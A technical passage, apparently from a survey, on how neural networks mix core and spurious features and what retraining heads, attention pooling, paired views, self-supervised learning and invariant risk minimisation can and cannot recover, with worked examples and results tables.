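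Balanced data are usually scarce, so the head needs some regularisation. For Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues had about 500 balanced images and 2,048 coordinates. With fewer images than coordinates, many heads can fit the data perfectly, and some use the background. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights, which sets many of them to zero, raised worst-group accuracy from 87.7% to 92.9%. This penalty helps if some coordinates mostly encode core features. But if the coordinates mix core and spurious features in nearly the same proportions, the head needs large opposing weights to separate them, and the penalty discourages such weights.

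Noise also affects which mixture a network learns in the first place. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, analyse two-layer linear networks. In their model, the label is the core signal plus noise of variance $\eta_C^2$. The spurious feature is the label plus noise of variance $\eta_S^2$ in training, but at test it is only the noise. The best predictor for the training data gives the core signal the weight

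$$\alpha=\frac{\eta_S^2}{\eta_C^2+\eta_S^2}$$

and the spurious feature the weight $1-\alpha$. If the network has a single hidden unit, that unit stores this weighted sum, and a new head can only rescale it.

Suppose the core signal has variance 1, the core noise 0.1 and the spurious noise 0.4. Then $\alpha=0.8$, and the best rescaling gives a test error of 0.124, close to the unavoidable 0.1. If we swap the two noise levels, $\alpha$ falls to 0.2. The head would have to multiply the hidden unit by five to restore the core signal, but this would also amplify the spurious noise. The best rescaling now gives an error of 1.02, compared with an unavoidable 0.4 and with 1.4 for always predicting the mean.

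Ye and colleagues prove related bounds for wider networks. When the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise, long training followed by fitting a new head gives an error of at most $1+\eta_C^2/\eta_S^2$ times the optimum. When the core noise is much larger, the error can be far above the optimum. In their Dominoes experiments, training with noisier core features left a representation on which a new head did worse than on the initial ImageNet features. Waterbirds is a favourable case because the bird determines the label almost perfectly, while the background disagrees with the label 5% of the time.

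DFR can fail even when data is plentiful. Kirichenko and colleagues tried to make an ImageNet network rely on shape instead of texture by fitting a new head to about 1.2 million images whose original texture had been replaced by style transfer. On test images where shape and texture conflict, the share of decisions that followed shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. A network trained from scratch on the same altered images reached 81.4%, so the frozen representation must have limited what the head could do. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested DFR on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and also concluded that it can improve worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

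### Measuring how much each part matters

Chew and Wang looked for the source of the mixing in convolutional networks. They used ten-class Dominoes images, again with the digit as the spurious half. The digit matched its usual class in about 95% of the 43,960 training images, and another 1,000 balanced images were available for retraining.

Their *Core Effect Percentage* (CEP) compares the effects of swapping the core or the spurious half for one from another image. Let $f$ be any output of the network, from a single coordinate to the full prediction. If $x^{C}$ is the image with a new core half and $x^{S}$ the image with a new spurious half, then

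$$E_C=\lVert f(x)-f(x^{C})\rVert_1,\qquad E_S=\lVert f(x)-f(x^{S})\rVert_1,$$

$$\mathrm{CEP}=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{E_C}{E_C+E_S}\right]\times100\%,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute values. A CEP near 100% means that the output depends mainly on the core half, and one near 0% that it depends mainly on the spurious half.

We can't tell from a single coordinate's CEP of 50% which kind of mixture the representation contains. If each replacement flips the sign of one feature, $c+s$ and $c-s$ each have a CEP of 50%, but a head that adds them has a CEP of 100% because $s$ cancels. If the representation contains only $c+s$, every linear head that uses it has a CEP of 50%. We therefore have to measure the CEP of the retrained head's predictions as well as that of each coordinate.

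### How pooling merges locations

The last convolutional layer of Chew and Wang's network produces 512 *feature maps*, also called channels. Each is a small grid of numbers, and each number depends mostly on one region of the image. *Global average pooling* then replaces each grid with its average, giving the 512 coordinates that the head receives.

After ordinary training, whole channels typically had a CEP of around 50%, but most individual locations in their feature maps were close to 0% or 100%. The same channel responded to both the digit at the top of the image and the object at the bottom, and averaging combined the two responses.

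Chew and Wang replaced the average with a weighted sum, using an attention module to compute the weights from each image's feature maps. They trained this module and a new head on the balanced images and left the convolutional layers frozen. They also tried two extensions of DFR, one that adds a fully connected layer to the head and one that retrains the last convolutional layer too.

The table gives the CEP of the predictions. The last column uses Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that influence a prediction, and shows how much of the highlighting falls on the core half.

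| Method | CEP | Highlighting on the core half |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.9% | 66.8% |
| DFR | 81.6% | 70.0% |
| DFR with an extra layer | 83.0% | 82.5% |
| DFR with the last convolutional layer retrained | 85.7% | 79.6% |
| Attention pooling | 95.2% | 95.8% |
| Ordinary training without the spurious link | 95.6% | 91.0% |

The two measures rank the extensions of DFR differently, but on both, attention pooling does about as well as or better than a network trained on data without the correlation. When Chew and Wang trained the attention module to predict the digit instead, the CEP fell to 6.1%. The frozen feature maps therefore contained both features in usable form, and the labels of the balanced data determined which one the module selected.

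The reason DFR reached only 81.6% is less clear. Pooling averages the two halves together within each channel, but if different channels mix them in different proportions, a head could still cancel the spurious part. Averaging may have destroyed the information needed to do this, or 1,000 images may have been too few to find the right weights for 512 coordinates and ten classes. Attention pooling succeeded with the same images, so they were enough once the module could weight locations differently. Repeating DFR with many more balanced images would help distinguish the two explanations.

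### Other datasets and the limits of the pooling account

Chew and Wang also measured accuracy on bias-conflicting test images from six datasets. Spawrious contains generated pictures of dogs, and Spuco-Animals contains pictures of birds and dogs. The background is the spurious feature in both. UrbanCars contains pictures of cars with two spurious cues.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DFR | Attention pooling |
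|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.6% | 79.0% |
| Spawrious | 89.2% | 95.0% | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| Waterbirds | 67.4% | 76.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |
| Spuco-Animals | 39.8% | 65.3% | 63.2% | 67.1% |
| CelebA | 90.8% | 95.0% | 96.2% | 97.4% |
| UrbanCars | 73.0% | 82.2% | 87.1% | 89.7% |

Attention pooling beat DFR on all six, by between 1.2 and 4.0 points, though Group DRO did better on Waterbirds. These networks started from random weights, so the Waterbirds figures are not comparable with those of Kirichenko and colleagues. On Dominoes, accuracy improved much less than CEP, by 3.4 points against 13.6. CEP measures how far the output moves, and an output can move a long way without changing the predicted class.

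The method requires the core and spurious features to occupy at least partly different places in the image. In Colored MNIST, the colour covers the strokes of the digit, and attention pooling did no better than DFR. Dominoes is the opposite extreme because its two halves never overlap. Pooling may therefore cause less of the mixing in ordinary photographs than it does in Dominoes.

CEP requires images with swappable parts. Swapping parts is easy in Dominoes, but nobody can change the gender of a face in CelebA and leave everything else unchanged. The explanation also applies only to networks that average over locations. Chew and Wang found gains over DFR in three families of convolutional networks (ResNet, EfficientNet and DenseNet), but a network without an averaging layer must mix its features in some other way.

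### Splitting the representation into three parts

If the mixture is linear and invertible, one can also try to undo it before fitting the head. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) studied this on Waterbirds in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, using three frozen pretrained networks. They first tried deleting the spurious coordinates. Using a mask of the bird's pixels for every training image, they calculated how strongly each coordinate responded to the bird and to the background.

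Even with this knowledge, deleting coordinates helped only a little. For a ResNet-50, a head trained on all 2,048 coordinates reached 60.2% accuracy in the worst group, and keeping only the 100 coordinates most focused on the bird raised this to 67.7%. A head trained on the full representation with balanced data reached 82.9%. A linear head could thus recover much more than deletion did, as in the example of $c+s$ and $c-s$, where deleting either coordinate leaves a mixture of $c$ and $s$.

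When Darbinyan and colleagues rotated the ResNet-50 representation at random before selecting coordinates, the advantage disappeared, so the original coordinates were not arbitrary mixtures. In DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels, they found no clearly spurious coordinates even before rotation, and keeping only the best 100 coordinates lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.5% to 79.8%.

They then trained a linear autoencoder. Its encoder maps the representation $z$ to a core part $z_C$, a spurious part $z_S$ and a part $z_N$ for everything else, and its decoder reconstructs $z$ as $\hat z$ from all three. The loss is

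$$\mathrm{CE}(\hat y,y)+\mathrm{CE}(\hat s,s)+10\,\lVert\hat z-z\rVert+50\,\mathrm{HSIC}(z_C,z_S).$$

The first two terms are cross-entropies that train $z_C$ to predict the bird label $y$ and $z_S$ to predict the background label $s$. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures both linear and nonlinear statistical dependence. Darbinyan and colleagues repeated images from the rare groups until all four groups were equally common, which makes $y$ and $s$ independent in the training data, so the HSIC penalty need not damage clean parts.

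The table gives worst-group accuracies. The heads in the first three rows learned from the correlated training data.

| Input to the head | ResNet-50 | RegNetY | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole representation | 60.2% | 83.5% | 88.5% |
| Core part | 78.7% | 87.4% | 93.5% |
| Core part, 20 directions of greatest variance | 81.7% | 90.4% | 94.0% |
| Whole representation, balanced training data | 82.9% | 94.1% | 94.6% |

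The encoder helps by making the background harder for a linear head to use, so that even a head trained on correlated data relies mostly on the bird. For ResNet-50 and DINOv2, this almost closed the gap to balanced training. The encoder cannot add information, and an encoder followed by a linear head is still a linear function of $z$.

But the core part was probably not free of the background. Keeping only 20 directions improved worst-group performance in all three networks, which suggests that the discarded directions still carried spurious information. The loss allows this because the spurious part only has to predict whether the background is land or water, so other details of the scene can end up in $z_C$ if they are independent of what $z_S$ stores. No term in the loss prevents $z_N$ from mixing bird and background information either, so the method does not guarantee block separation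 of the whole representation.

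## Paired examples can identify one branch and leave the other mixed

Darbinyan and colleagues' autoencoder needed labels for both the bird and the background in every image. Another approach uses pairs of inputs known to share one factor while others vary, so nobody has to record the factor's value. These pairs can come from altering the same image in two ways (data augmentation), or from video, stereo cameras or matched photographs. Shu and colleagues point out that collecting pictures of different people wearing the same glasses is easier than defining labels for styles of glasses.

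Let $c$ be the factor that a pair shares, $v$ everything that varies, and $x=f(v,c)$ the image, where $f$ is invertible. In Waterbirds, pasting one bird onto two backgrounds makes a pair in which $c$ is the bird. An encoder computes two codes from the image, $\hat c$ for the shared factor and $\hat v$ for the rest.

### Why equal codes identify the shared factor

Suppose training makes $\hat c$ equal for the two images in every pair, and a decoder can rebuild each image from $\hat c$ and $\hat v$ together. Suppose also that there are twelve images, one for each combination of three birds and four backgrounds, and that $\hat v$ can take only four values.

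1. Any two images of the same bird can form a pair, so they have the same $\hat c$. The shared code therefore depends on the bird alone.
2. If two birds had the same $\hat c$, only $\hat v$ could distinguish their eight images. It has four values, so some images would have identical codes, and the decoder could not rebuild them all.
3. Each bird therefore has its own value of $\hat c$, which means that $\hat c=\phi(c)$ for some invertible $\phi$.

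For continuous factors, suppose the codes have exactly as many coordinates as the factors and the encoder is smooth with a smooth inverse. The derivatives of the codes with respect to the factors form the matrix

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}\partial\hat c/\partial c & 0\\ \partial\hat v/\partial c & \partial\hat v/\partial v\end{pmatrix}.$$

The block $\partial\hat c/\partial v$ is zero because $\hat c$ does not change with $v$. The determinant of $J$ is therefore the product of the determinants of its two diagonal blocks. Since it cannot be zero, $\partial\hat c/\partial c$ is invertible, so the shared code keeps all the information about $c$, at least locally.

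Nothing restricts the lower-left block, which describes how $\hat v$ changes with $c$. In the small example, the values of $\hat v$ can correspond to the four backgrounds in a different order for each bird. If the value 1 means a lake for one bird and a forest for another, $\hat v$ is mixed, although the decoder still rebuilds every image.

### The shortcut problem

The argument fails if $\hat v$ can take more values. With twelve, it could assign a different value to each of the twelve images while $\hat c$ stayed constant. The shared codes would agree across every pair and reconstruction would be perfect, but $\hat c$ would contain no information. Szabó, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation*, call this the *shortcut problem*. Their autoencoder rebuilds each image from its own $\hat v$ and its partner's $\hat c$, but this does not prevent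 the shortcut, because the decoder can ignore $\hat c$.

One remedy is to shrink $\hat v$, which takes trial and error. Szabó and colleagues prefer to add a discriminator that takes pairs of images as input. Some are real pairs showing the same car. Others pair a real image $x_1$ with an image decoded from the $\hat c$ of $x_1$ and the $\hat v$ of an unrelated image $x_3$. If the decoder used only $\hat v$, it would draw the car from $x_3$, and the discriminator would detect the mismatch. To fool a perfect discriminator, the decoder has to draw the car from $x_1$, and only $\hat c$ contains information about that car. This makes $\hat c$ complete, but $\hat v$ may still contain a second copy of the car type that the decoder does not use.

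They tested this on rendered images of about 3,000 cars, each from 24 viewpoints. Without the discriminator, a two-dimensional $\hat v$ separated the viewpoints well, but a 128-dimensional one allowed the shortcut. With the discriminator, the size of $\hat v$ made no difference to image quality. Neither branch can be trusted without a safeguard of this kind. Hu, Szabó and colleagues (2017), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation by Mixing Them*, met the same problem when swapping codes without known pairs, and added a classifier trained to identify which image supplied each code.

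### The reference ambiguity

Even without the shortcut, pairs that share $c$ do not determine how $\hat v$ represents the varying factor. Szabó and colleagues show this with two equally common car types, $c=0$ and $c=1$, and a viewpoint angle $v$ that is uniform between −180° and 180°. The encoder stores

$$\hat c=c,\qquad \hat v=(2c-1)\,v,$$

so the viewpoint code is $v$ for one car and $-v$ for the other.

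| Car type | True viewpoint | $\hat c$ | $\hat v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30° | 1 | 30° |
| 0 | 30° | 0 | −30° |
| 0 | −30° | 0 | 30° |

This encoder meets every training requirement. The shared codes agree across pairs. Reconstruction is exact because the decoder can recover $v$ by multiplying $\hat v$ by $2c-1$ again, as $(2c-1)^2=1$. The mirrored angle is also uniform for both cars, so combining codes from different images produces the same distribution of pairs as the real data, and even a perfect discriminator cannot distinguish the two.

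The angle that $\hat v$ represents nevertheless depends on the car. If we take $\hat v$ from car 1 at 30° and use it to draw car 0, the decoder draws car 0 at −30° instead of 30°. Szabó and colleagues call this the *reference ambiguity*, because each car has its own reference system for angles. No amount of data of this kind can resolve it. Probing $\hat v$ for the car type would not reveal it either, because the two are statistically independent. The mirrored code is the earlier code $(C,\,CS)$ with an angle in place of a sign.

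Their general result requires only that two values of $v$ be equally probable. (The map printed in the proof gives both values the same code, which no decoder could undo, but exchanging the two values for half of the cars gives the intended result.)

The ambiguity did not appear with cars rendered on a white background. With photographs as backgrounds, the model transferred most viewpoints correctly but some incorrectly. This fits Shu and colleagues' finding that trained models often separate factors better than their supervision guarantees.

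This design identifies the branch that encodes whatever the pairs share, which need not be the core feature. For example, photographs from a fixed wildlife camera share a background while the animals change. Requiring equal codes across these photographs would identify the background but could leave the core branch mixed. Identifying the core branch requires pairs that share the core feature.

### Pairs for both factors

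Shu and colleagues prove that pairs sharing one factor guarantee consistency for that factor's code but not restrictiveness. In the car example, with $\hat v$ fixed at 30°, changing $\hat c$ from 1 to 0 changes the car type, as it should, but also turns the car from 30° to −30°.

A second set of pairs, showing different cars from the same viewpoint, removes the ambiguity. These pairs require equal viewpoint codes, so the mirrored code would need $v=-v$, which is false at almost every angle. If a model reproduces the distributions of both kinds of pair, both branches can be trusted. But building the second set requires knowing when two different cars face the same way, and Szabó and colleagues describe such alignment as expensive to label.

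Shu and colleagues trained generative models with pairs for every factor on five datasets, and the models scored consistently high on disentanglement. Their theory also allows less precise pairs. For example, if size and colour change in one set of pairs, and colour and shape change in another, training on both sets guarantees restrictiveness for colour. Five of six such experiments agreed with the theory, and Shu and colleagues attribute the exception to a training setting that kept the model from matching the data.

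### When the varying factor depends on the shared one

Szabó and colleagues assume that $c$ and $v$ are independent, which rules out the correlation that makes a feature spurious in the first place. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* drops this assumption. Its theorem calls $c$ content and $v$ style, and assumes that:

- content is exactly the same in both views;
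- every style coordinate has some chance of changing, alone or with others, and its new value can fall anywhere in a small region around the old one;
- $f$ is smooth and has a smooth inverse, and the factors are continuous with a joint density that is positive almost everywhere;
- the number of content coordinates is known.

Content may be correlated with style and may cause it, but style cannot cause content, because content has to stay the same when style changes. The positive density assumption rules out only links so strict that some combinations of content and style never occur.

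The version closest to common practice trains an encoder $g$, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x)-g(\tilde x)\rVert^2-H(g(x)),$$

where $x$ and $\tilde x$ are the two views and $H$ is entropy, which is highest when the codes fill the available space evenly. Contrastive learning, which pulls the codes of a pair together and pushes those of different images apart, approximates this objective.

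The percentile construction of Hyvarinen and Pajunen, applied to content alone, gives codes that never differ between views and fill the space evenly. This minimises both terms at once, so any other minimiser must do the same. If a minimiser's code changed with style anywhere, it would do so throughout a small region. Some pairs would fall in that region and have different codes, so the first term would not be zero. The code therefore depends on content alone. It must also keep all of the content, because merging different content values would prevent the codes from filling the space evenly.

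This guarantee covers only the content code. Another version of the theorem uses an invertible encoder with coordinates left over for style, but it does not guarantee what those coordinates contain.

In a simulation with five content and five style variables, regressions on the learned code explained 98% to 100% of the variance in content. When style depended on content, they also explained 80% of the variance in style, which need not mean that style had leaked into the code, because content itself predicts style. When content and style were unrelated to each other, the regressions still explained 37% of the variance in style. A code containing only content should have explained almost none of it, which suggests that some style had entered the trained code. In a further experiment, a code with more coordinates than the content used the spare ones for style, since doing so raises the entropy.

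### Later theorems

*Self-supervised* methods such as these learn without labels, and later work extends the theory to other kinds of pairs. *Understanding Latent Correlation-Based Multiview Learning and Self-Supervision* (2021) aims to recover both the shared part and the part private to each view, assuming the two are independent. Independence alone would not remove the reference ambiguity, because the mirrored viewpoint is also independent of the car type.

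*Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals under Nuisance* (Mikulasch and Zenke, 2026) studies the case where the shared factor itself changes randomly between views, as a bird's position does between video frames. It counts a factor as signal if earlier observations help predict it and as nuisance otherwise, so a background that stays the same throughout a video counts as signal. If the randomness is Gaussian and training reaches the ideal optimum, the signal is a linear function of the learned code plus a constant. If the code has as many coordinates as the signal, it contains only the signal, but extra coordinates can contain nuisance. In simulations with up to 20 signal dimensions, two ways of estimating the entropy recovered at least 98% of the variance on average, while a third recovered only 44% at 20 dimensions.

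Without known pairs, content and style can become arbitrarily entangled (*Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence*, 2026), so identification needs other assumptions. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) describes a result for unpaired data that assumes a sparse representation but doesn't require knowing the sizes of the two blocks.

### SplitJEPA's two steps

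*SplitJEPA* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies both blocks using two kinds of pairs and a stronger model of the data. A JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture) learns by predicting one observation's code from another's, without rebuilding the observation itself.

The first step uses pairs of successive states. The coordinates of the hidden state are independent standard Gaussians, and each has correlation $\rho$ with its next value. Training makes successive codes as similar as possible while keeping the code's coordinates uncorrelated, each with variance 1. Under these constraints, only linear codes are optimal. If $\rho=0.9$, for example, a coordinate $z$ has a correlation of 0.9 with its next value, but the correlation between $z^2$ and its next value is only 0.81. The first step therefore recovers the whole state up to a rotation or reflection, which may still mix $c$ with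 $v$.

The second step uses pairs that share $c$. With one coordinate of each kind and a rotation by an angle $\theta$, the codes are

$$\hat c=c\cos\theta-v\sin\theta,\qquad \hat v=c\sin\theta+v\cos\theta.$$

Only $v$ changes in such a pair, so $\hat c$ can be the same for both examples only if $\sin\theta=0$. Then $\hat c$ does not depend on $v$, and $\hat v$ does not depend on $c$. The same argument works for larger blocks, so both blocks are identifiable up to a rotation or reflection within each.

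The first step excludes mirrored codes because they are harder to predict. If $c$ and $v$ both have $\rho=0.9$, then $v$ multiplied by the sign of $c$ has a correlation of only 0.64 with its next value. The first step can exclude them only if $c$ changes between successive states. If every video shows a single car, the mirrored viewpoint is as predictable as the true one.

The model also takes $c$ and $v$ to be independent. Suppose instead that they are Gaussian with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The second step would still make $\hat c$ a function of $c$ alone, but $\hat v$ would have to be uncorrelated with it. Apart from its sign, it would be

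$$\hat v=\frac{v-0.8\,c}{0.6},$$

which is mixed. Both branches can therefore be trusted under SplitJEPA's assumptions, but with correlated features of this kind only the shared one can.

### What the invariant block can still contain

The shared or "invariant" block $\hat c$ excludes only what changes within the pairs. Hua and colleagues therefore require the differences in $v$, taken over all pairs, to cover every direction. If camera angle and lighting always change by equal amounts, the difference between angle and lighting never changes, so $\hat c$ can include it.

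Weak variation is also a problem. Let $A$ be the matrix that describes how $\hat c$ depends on $v$, let $\varepsilon$ be the mean squared disagreement between the shared codes of a pair, and let $\mu$ be the smallest mean squared change of $v$ in any direction. Then

$$\lVert A\rVert_F\le\sqrt{\varepsilon/\mu},$$

where the left-hand side is the root of the summed squared entries. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound is 0.1 if $\mu=1$. If $\mu=0.01$, the bound is 1, which with one coordinate of each kind would allow $\hat c$ to consist entirely of $v$.

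Hua and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with two independent blocks of four variables. All the codes in the table come from the same encoder, so they contain the same information and differ only in how they divide it.

| Codes | Shared block recovered ($R^2$) | Varying block recovered ($R^2$) | Dependence of $\hat c$ on $v$ ($\lVert A\rVert_F$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step only | 0.961 | 0.961 | 0.329 |
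| Second step, pairs shuffled | 0.713 | 0.710 | 1.060 |
| Second step, true pairs | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.003 |

The first step had already nearly separated the blocks here, so the second step had little mixing to remove. Another test mixed the two blocks before encoding, and the remaining dependence of $\hat c$ on $v$ was still only about 0.006.

They also trained simulated robots to push a cube. After the camera moved, robots using only the shared block brought the cube within 10 cm of its target in 71.5% of trials, compared with 75.3% using both blocks and 25.0% using a representation without the second step. These results show that the representation is useful, but they can't establish that the blocks are separate. The pairs were only approximate because they matched different executions of the same task.

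### Views that never change the background

Cropping or flipping a Waterbirds image does not change whether the background is land or water. If the pairs differ only in these ways, the background is part of $c$, and a perfect content code must include it.

*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* tests such cases on rendered images with seven object classes and known values for every other factor. The table gives the accuracy of predicting the class from the learned code (chance is 0.14) and the $R^2$ for two other factors.

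| How the two views differ | Class | Object hue | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Positions changed in the renderer | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.97 |

With crops alone, the code kept the background hue but lost most or all of the class information. The theorem predicts that it would keep both, since crops were supposed to change neither. When the renderer changed only the positions of the object and the light, the code kept both class and background hue, as predicted. The paper suggests that augmentations break the theorem's assumptions, for example by producing images that the renderer never could or by changing several factors in a correlated way. Its theorems also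 describe a perfect optimum, which training on finite data may not reach.

Varying the colours as well removed the background hue from the code and restored the class. Colour distortion was enough here because the background varied only in hue. Land and water also differ in texture, so pairs for Waterbirds would need new backgrounds before the shared branch could be trusted as a core branch.

### Views that also change the core feature

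An augmentation can also change the feature we want to keep. For example, turning a handwritten 6 upside down makes it look like a 9, and a small crop of a bird photo may leave out the bird. Colour distortion almost removed hue from the code, which would make it harder to recognise traffic lights. Under the theorem, anything that changes between views is style, even if it changes only rarely, so the content code drops it at the optimum.

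Such changes can be hard to foresee. For example, rotating the whole image also changes where the light seems to come from. With this rotation, the code explained only 23% of the variance in the light's position, compared with 90% when the renderer rotated only the object. The paper advises particular care in safety-critical uses such as medical imaging.

Matched texts raise the same problem. In Veitch and colleagues' example, two versions of a review that differ in enthusiasm would also differ in level of detail, so the shared code would have to exclude level of detail. A second branch could keep it, but might mix it with other features.

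## What environments and assumptions about the data identify

Most datasets do not contain paired examples, but many combine several groups of data, such as photographs from different cameras, records from different hospitals, or sales from different years. These groups can serve as environments, but Arjovsky and colleagues point out that researchers often discard the record of which examples belong to which group. The handwritten digits in MNIST, for example, came from different writers under different conditions, and the dataset's creators shuffled them so that the training and test sets would have a similar mix.

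### What invariant risk minimisation requires

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) keeps the parts separate. If $R^e$ is the expected loss in environment $e$, IRM looks for a representation $h$ and a head $c$ that solve

$$\min_{h,\,c}\ \sum_e R^e(c\circ h)\quad\text{subject to}\quad c\in\arg\min_{\bar c}R^e(\bar c\circ h)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

The constraint means that no other head would do better on this representation in any single environment.

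Unlike an ordinary loss, this constraint applies to the representation as well as the predictions. Sevetlidis's construction appends a record of the background to the representation of the bird, and the head ignores that record. If the bird doesn't fully determine the label, a head that also used the background would do better in each environment, so the enlarged representation violates the constraint.

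The version that people train loses this protection. Each constraint contains an optimisation problem of its own, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace them with a penalty:

$$\min_f\ \sum_e\Big[R^e(f)+\lambda\,\Big(\tfrac{\partial}{\partial w}R^e(w f)\big|_{w=1}\Big)^2\Big].$$

Here $f$ is the entire predictor and $w$ is a single number fixed at 1. The penalty is zero when rescaling the output would not lower the loss in any environment. The penalty depends only on the predictions, so the hidden layers can encode all the information about the background if later layers ignore it.

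### How many environments the linear case needs

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out when the original, constrained problem has the right solution. In their model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The core features are Gaussian with mean $y\mu_C$, where $\mu_C$ is the same in every environment, and the spurious features are Gaussian with mean $y\mu_e$, where $\mu_e$ depends on the environment. The input is an invertible function of both, and they assume unlimited data from each environment.

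Take one core feature with $\mu_C=1$ and two background features, greenness and brightness, all with variance 1. In one environment $\mu_e=(2,0)$, so only greenness predicts the label, and in the other $\mu_e=(0,2)$, so only brightness does. Neither background feature is stable. But the combination

$$u=\frac{\text{greenness}+\text{brightness}}{\sqrt2}$$

has mean $\sqrt2\,y$ and variance 1 in both environments. The best weight on $u$ is therefore the same in both, and IRM has no reason to reject it. The table shows what this does to accuracy when the two labels are equally common. In the new environment $\mu_e=(-2,0)$, so greenness predicts the opposite label.

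| Features the predictor uses | Both training environments | New environment |
|---|---|---|
| Core feature | 84% | 84% |
| $u$ | 92% | 8% |
| Core feature and $u$ | 96% | 28% |

All three predictors satisfy the constraint, and IRM selects the last because its training loss is lower than with the core feature alone. A third training environment with $\mu_e=(1,3)$ would rule out $u$, because the mean of $u$ there is $2.83\,y$. Every other combination of the two background features already behaves differently in the first two environments, so only the core feature would remain.

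Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that this holds in general when the input is a linear function of the features. If there are more environments than spurious dimensions, then, barring coincidences, every linear representation that satisfies the constraint and has a nonzero head excludes the spurious features. Otherwise, some representation that includes spurious features satisfies the constraint and has a lower loss than the best predictor that uses only core features.

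Colored MNIST has two training environments and a single spurious quantity, so it is on the favourable side of this threshold. Few photograph collections would be. If backgrounds varied in 100 dimensions, IRM would need at least 101 environments. (An earlier sufficient condition by Arjovsky and colleagues would require 121 if there were also five core dimensions.)

### Why the nonlinear case fails

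In the linear case, each new environment rules out some combinations of spurious features. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that this reasoning breaks down when the representation can be nonlinear. They construct a predictor that changes its behaviour at the edge of the training data:

1. Draw a ball around the average spurious features of each class in each training environment, large enough to contain almost all of that environment's examples.
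2. Inside the balls, let the representation contain only the core features.
3. Outside them, let it contain the spurious features too, and let the head use them as ordinary training would.

With 100 spurious dimensions and balls with a radius of about 14 standard deviations, at most four training examples in a million fall outside the balls, so the penalty for instability is tiny and the predictor looks almost perfectly invariant. But if a new environment's averages are far enough from those of every training environment, nearly every example falls outside the balls and the predictor relies on the background. If the spurious correlations are also strongly reversed there, it can get more than 97% of the examples wrong.

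The theorem shows that a nearly optimal solution of this kind exists, but not that training finds it. A real network might extend its behaviour more smoothly beyond the training data. If it did, the cause would be the network's inductive bias, because the objective does not distinguish the smoother solution from the constructed one. Environments that covered the whole range of spurious features would rule out the construction, but Rosenfeld and colleagues expect ordinary training to do about as well as training with this objective on such data.

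### Core features that are not stable

IRM can also discard a core feature. Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance*, consider a target that two features cause, one of them in a way that varies:

$$y=x_1+k_e\,x_2+\text{noise},\qquad k_e=+1\ \text{or}\ -1\ \text{depending on the environment}.$$

A word that one community uses as praise and another as an insult would behave like $x_2$. Because the weight on $x_2$ changes sign, IRM keeps only $x_1$. If both features and the noise have variance 1, dropping $x_2$ raises the mean squared error from 1 to 2.

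Choraria and colleagues suggest grouping the environments that share the same $k_e$ and applying IRM within each group, where $x_2$ is stable. Forming the groups requires outside knowledge, as does deciding which group a new environment belongs to. The case also shows a drawback of defining core features by stability, because $x_2$ directly causes the target but its link to the target is not stable across all environments.

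### Building environments from side information

When nobody has recorded the environments, no method can recover the core features from the pooled inputs and labels alone, as Lin and colleagues proved. Their own method, ZIN, therefore uses side information $Z$ about each example, such as its time or place. It learns a function $\rho(Z)$ that assigns examples to a chosen number of environments. The invariance penalty is

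$$\sum_k\big[R_k(c,h)-R_k(c_k,h)\big],$$

where $R_k$ is the loss in the $k$-th inferred environment and $c_k$ is the best head for that environment alone. ZIN chooses the split that makes this penalty as large as possible, and the representation that keeps the total loss low even under that split.

Write $H(Y\mid A)$ for the uncertainty about the label that remains once $A$ is known. Lin and colleagues prove that ZIN selects exactly the core features $C$ if, besides some technical assumptions, two conditions hold:

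- For every split, $H(Y\mid C,\rho(Z))=H(Y\mid C)$. Knowing the inferred environment adds nothing to what the core features reveal about the label.
- For each spurious feature $S_k$, some split makes $H(Y\mid S_k,\rho(Z))$ smaller than $H(Y\mid S_k)$ by at least a fixed amount. Its link to the label therefore differs between the inferred environments.

ZIN needs both conditions. If some split changes the core features' link to the label, ZIN will find that split, and a representation that omits part of the core features then achieves a lower objective. If no split changes a spurious feature's link to the label, ZIN includes the feature because it improves the predictions and adds no penalty.

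Colored MNIST satisfies both conditions when $Z$ is the environment record. The digit's shape matches the label 75% of the time in each environment, so knowing the shape leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty about the label, with or without the record. Colour matches the label 85% of the time in the pooled data, which leaves 0.610 bits. Knowing whether the environment's rate is 80% or 90% lowers the average to 0.595 bits. This small difference is enough for the theorem if the penalty has enough weight.

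Side information $Z$ derived from the label does not work for splitting data into environments. If $Z$ is a folder name that reveals the class, splitting by folder reduces the uncertainty about the label given the shape from 0.811 bits to zero, so even a perfectly stable core feature appears unstable. The same problem arises if a method can assign each labelled example to an environment individually, as EIIL does.

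Good side information is related to the label only through the core features. The month when a photograph was taken affects which birds were around, but once the bird is visible, the month should not help further in predicting its label. This assumption is a judgement about how the data arose, and testing it statistically would require already knowing which features are core.

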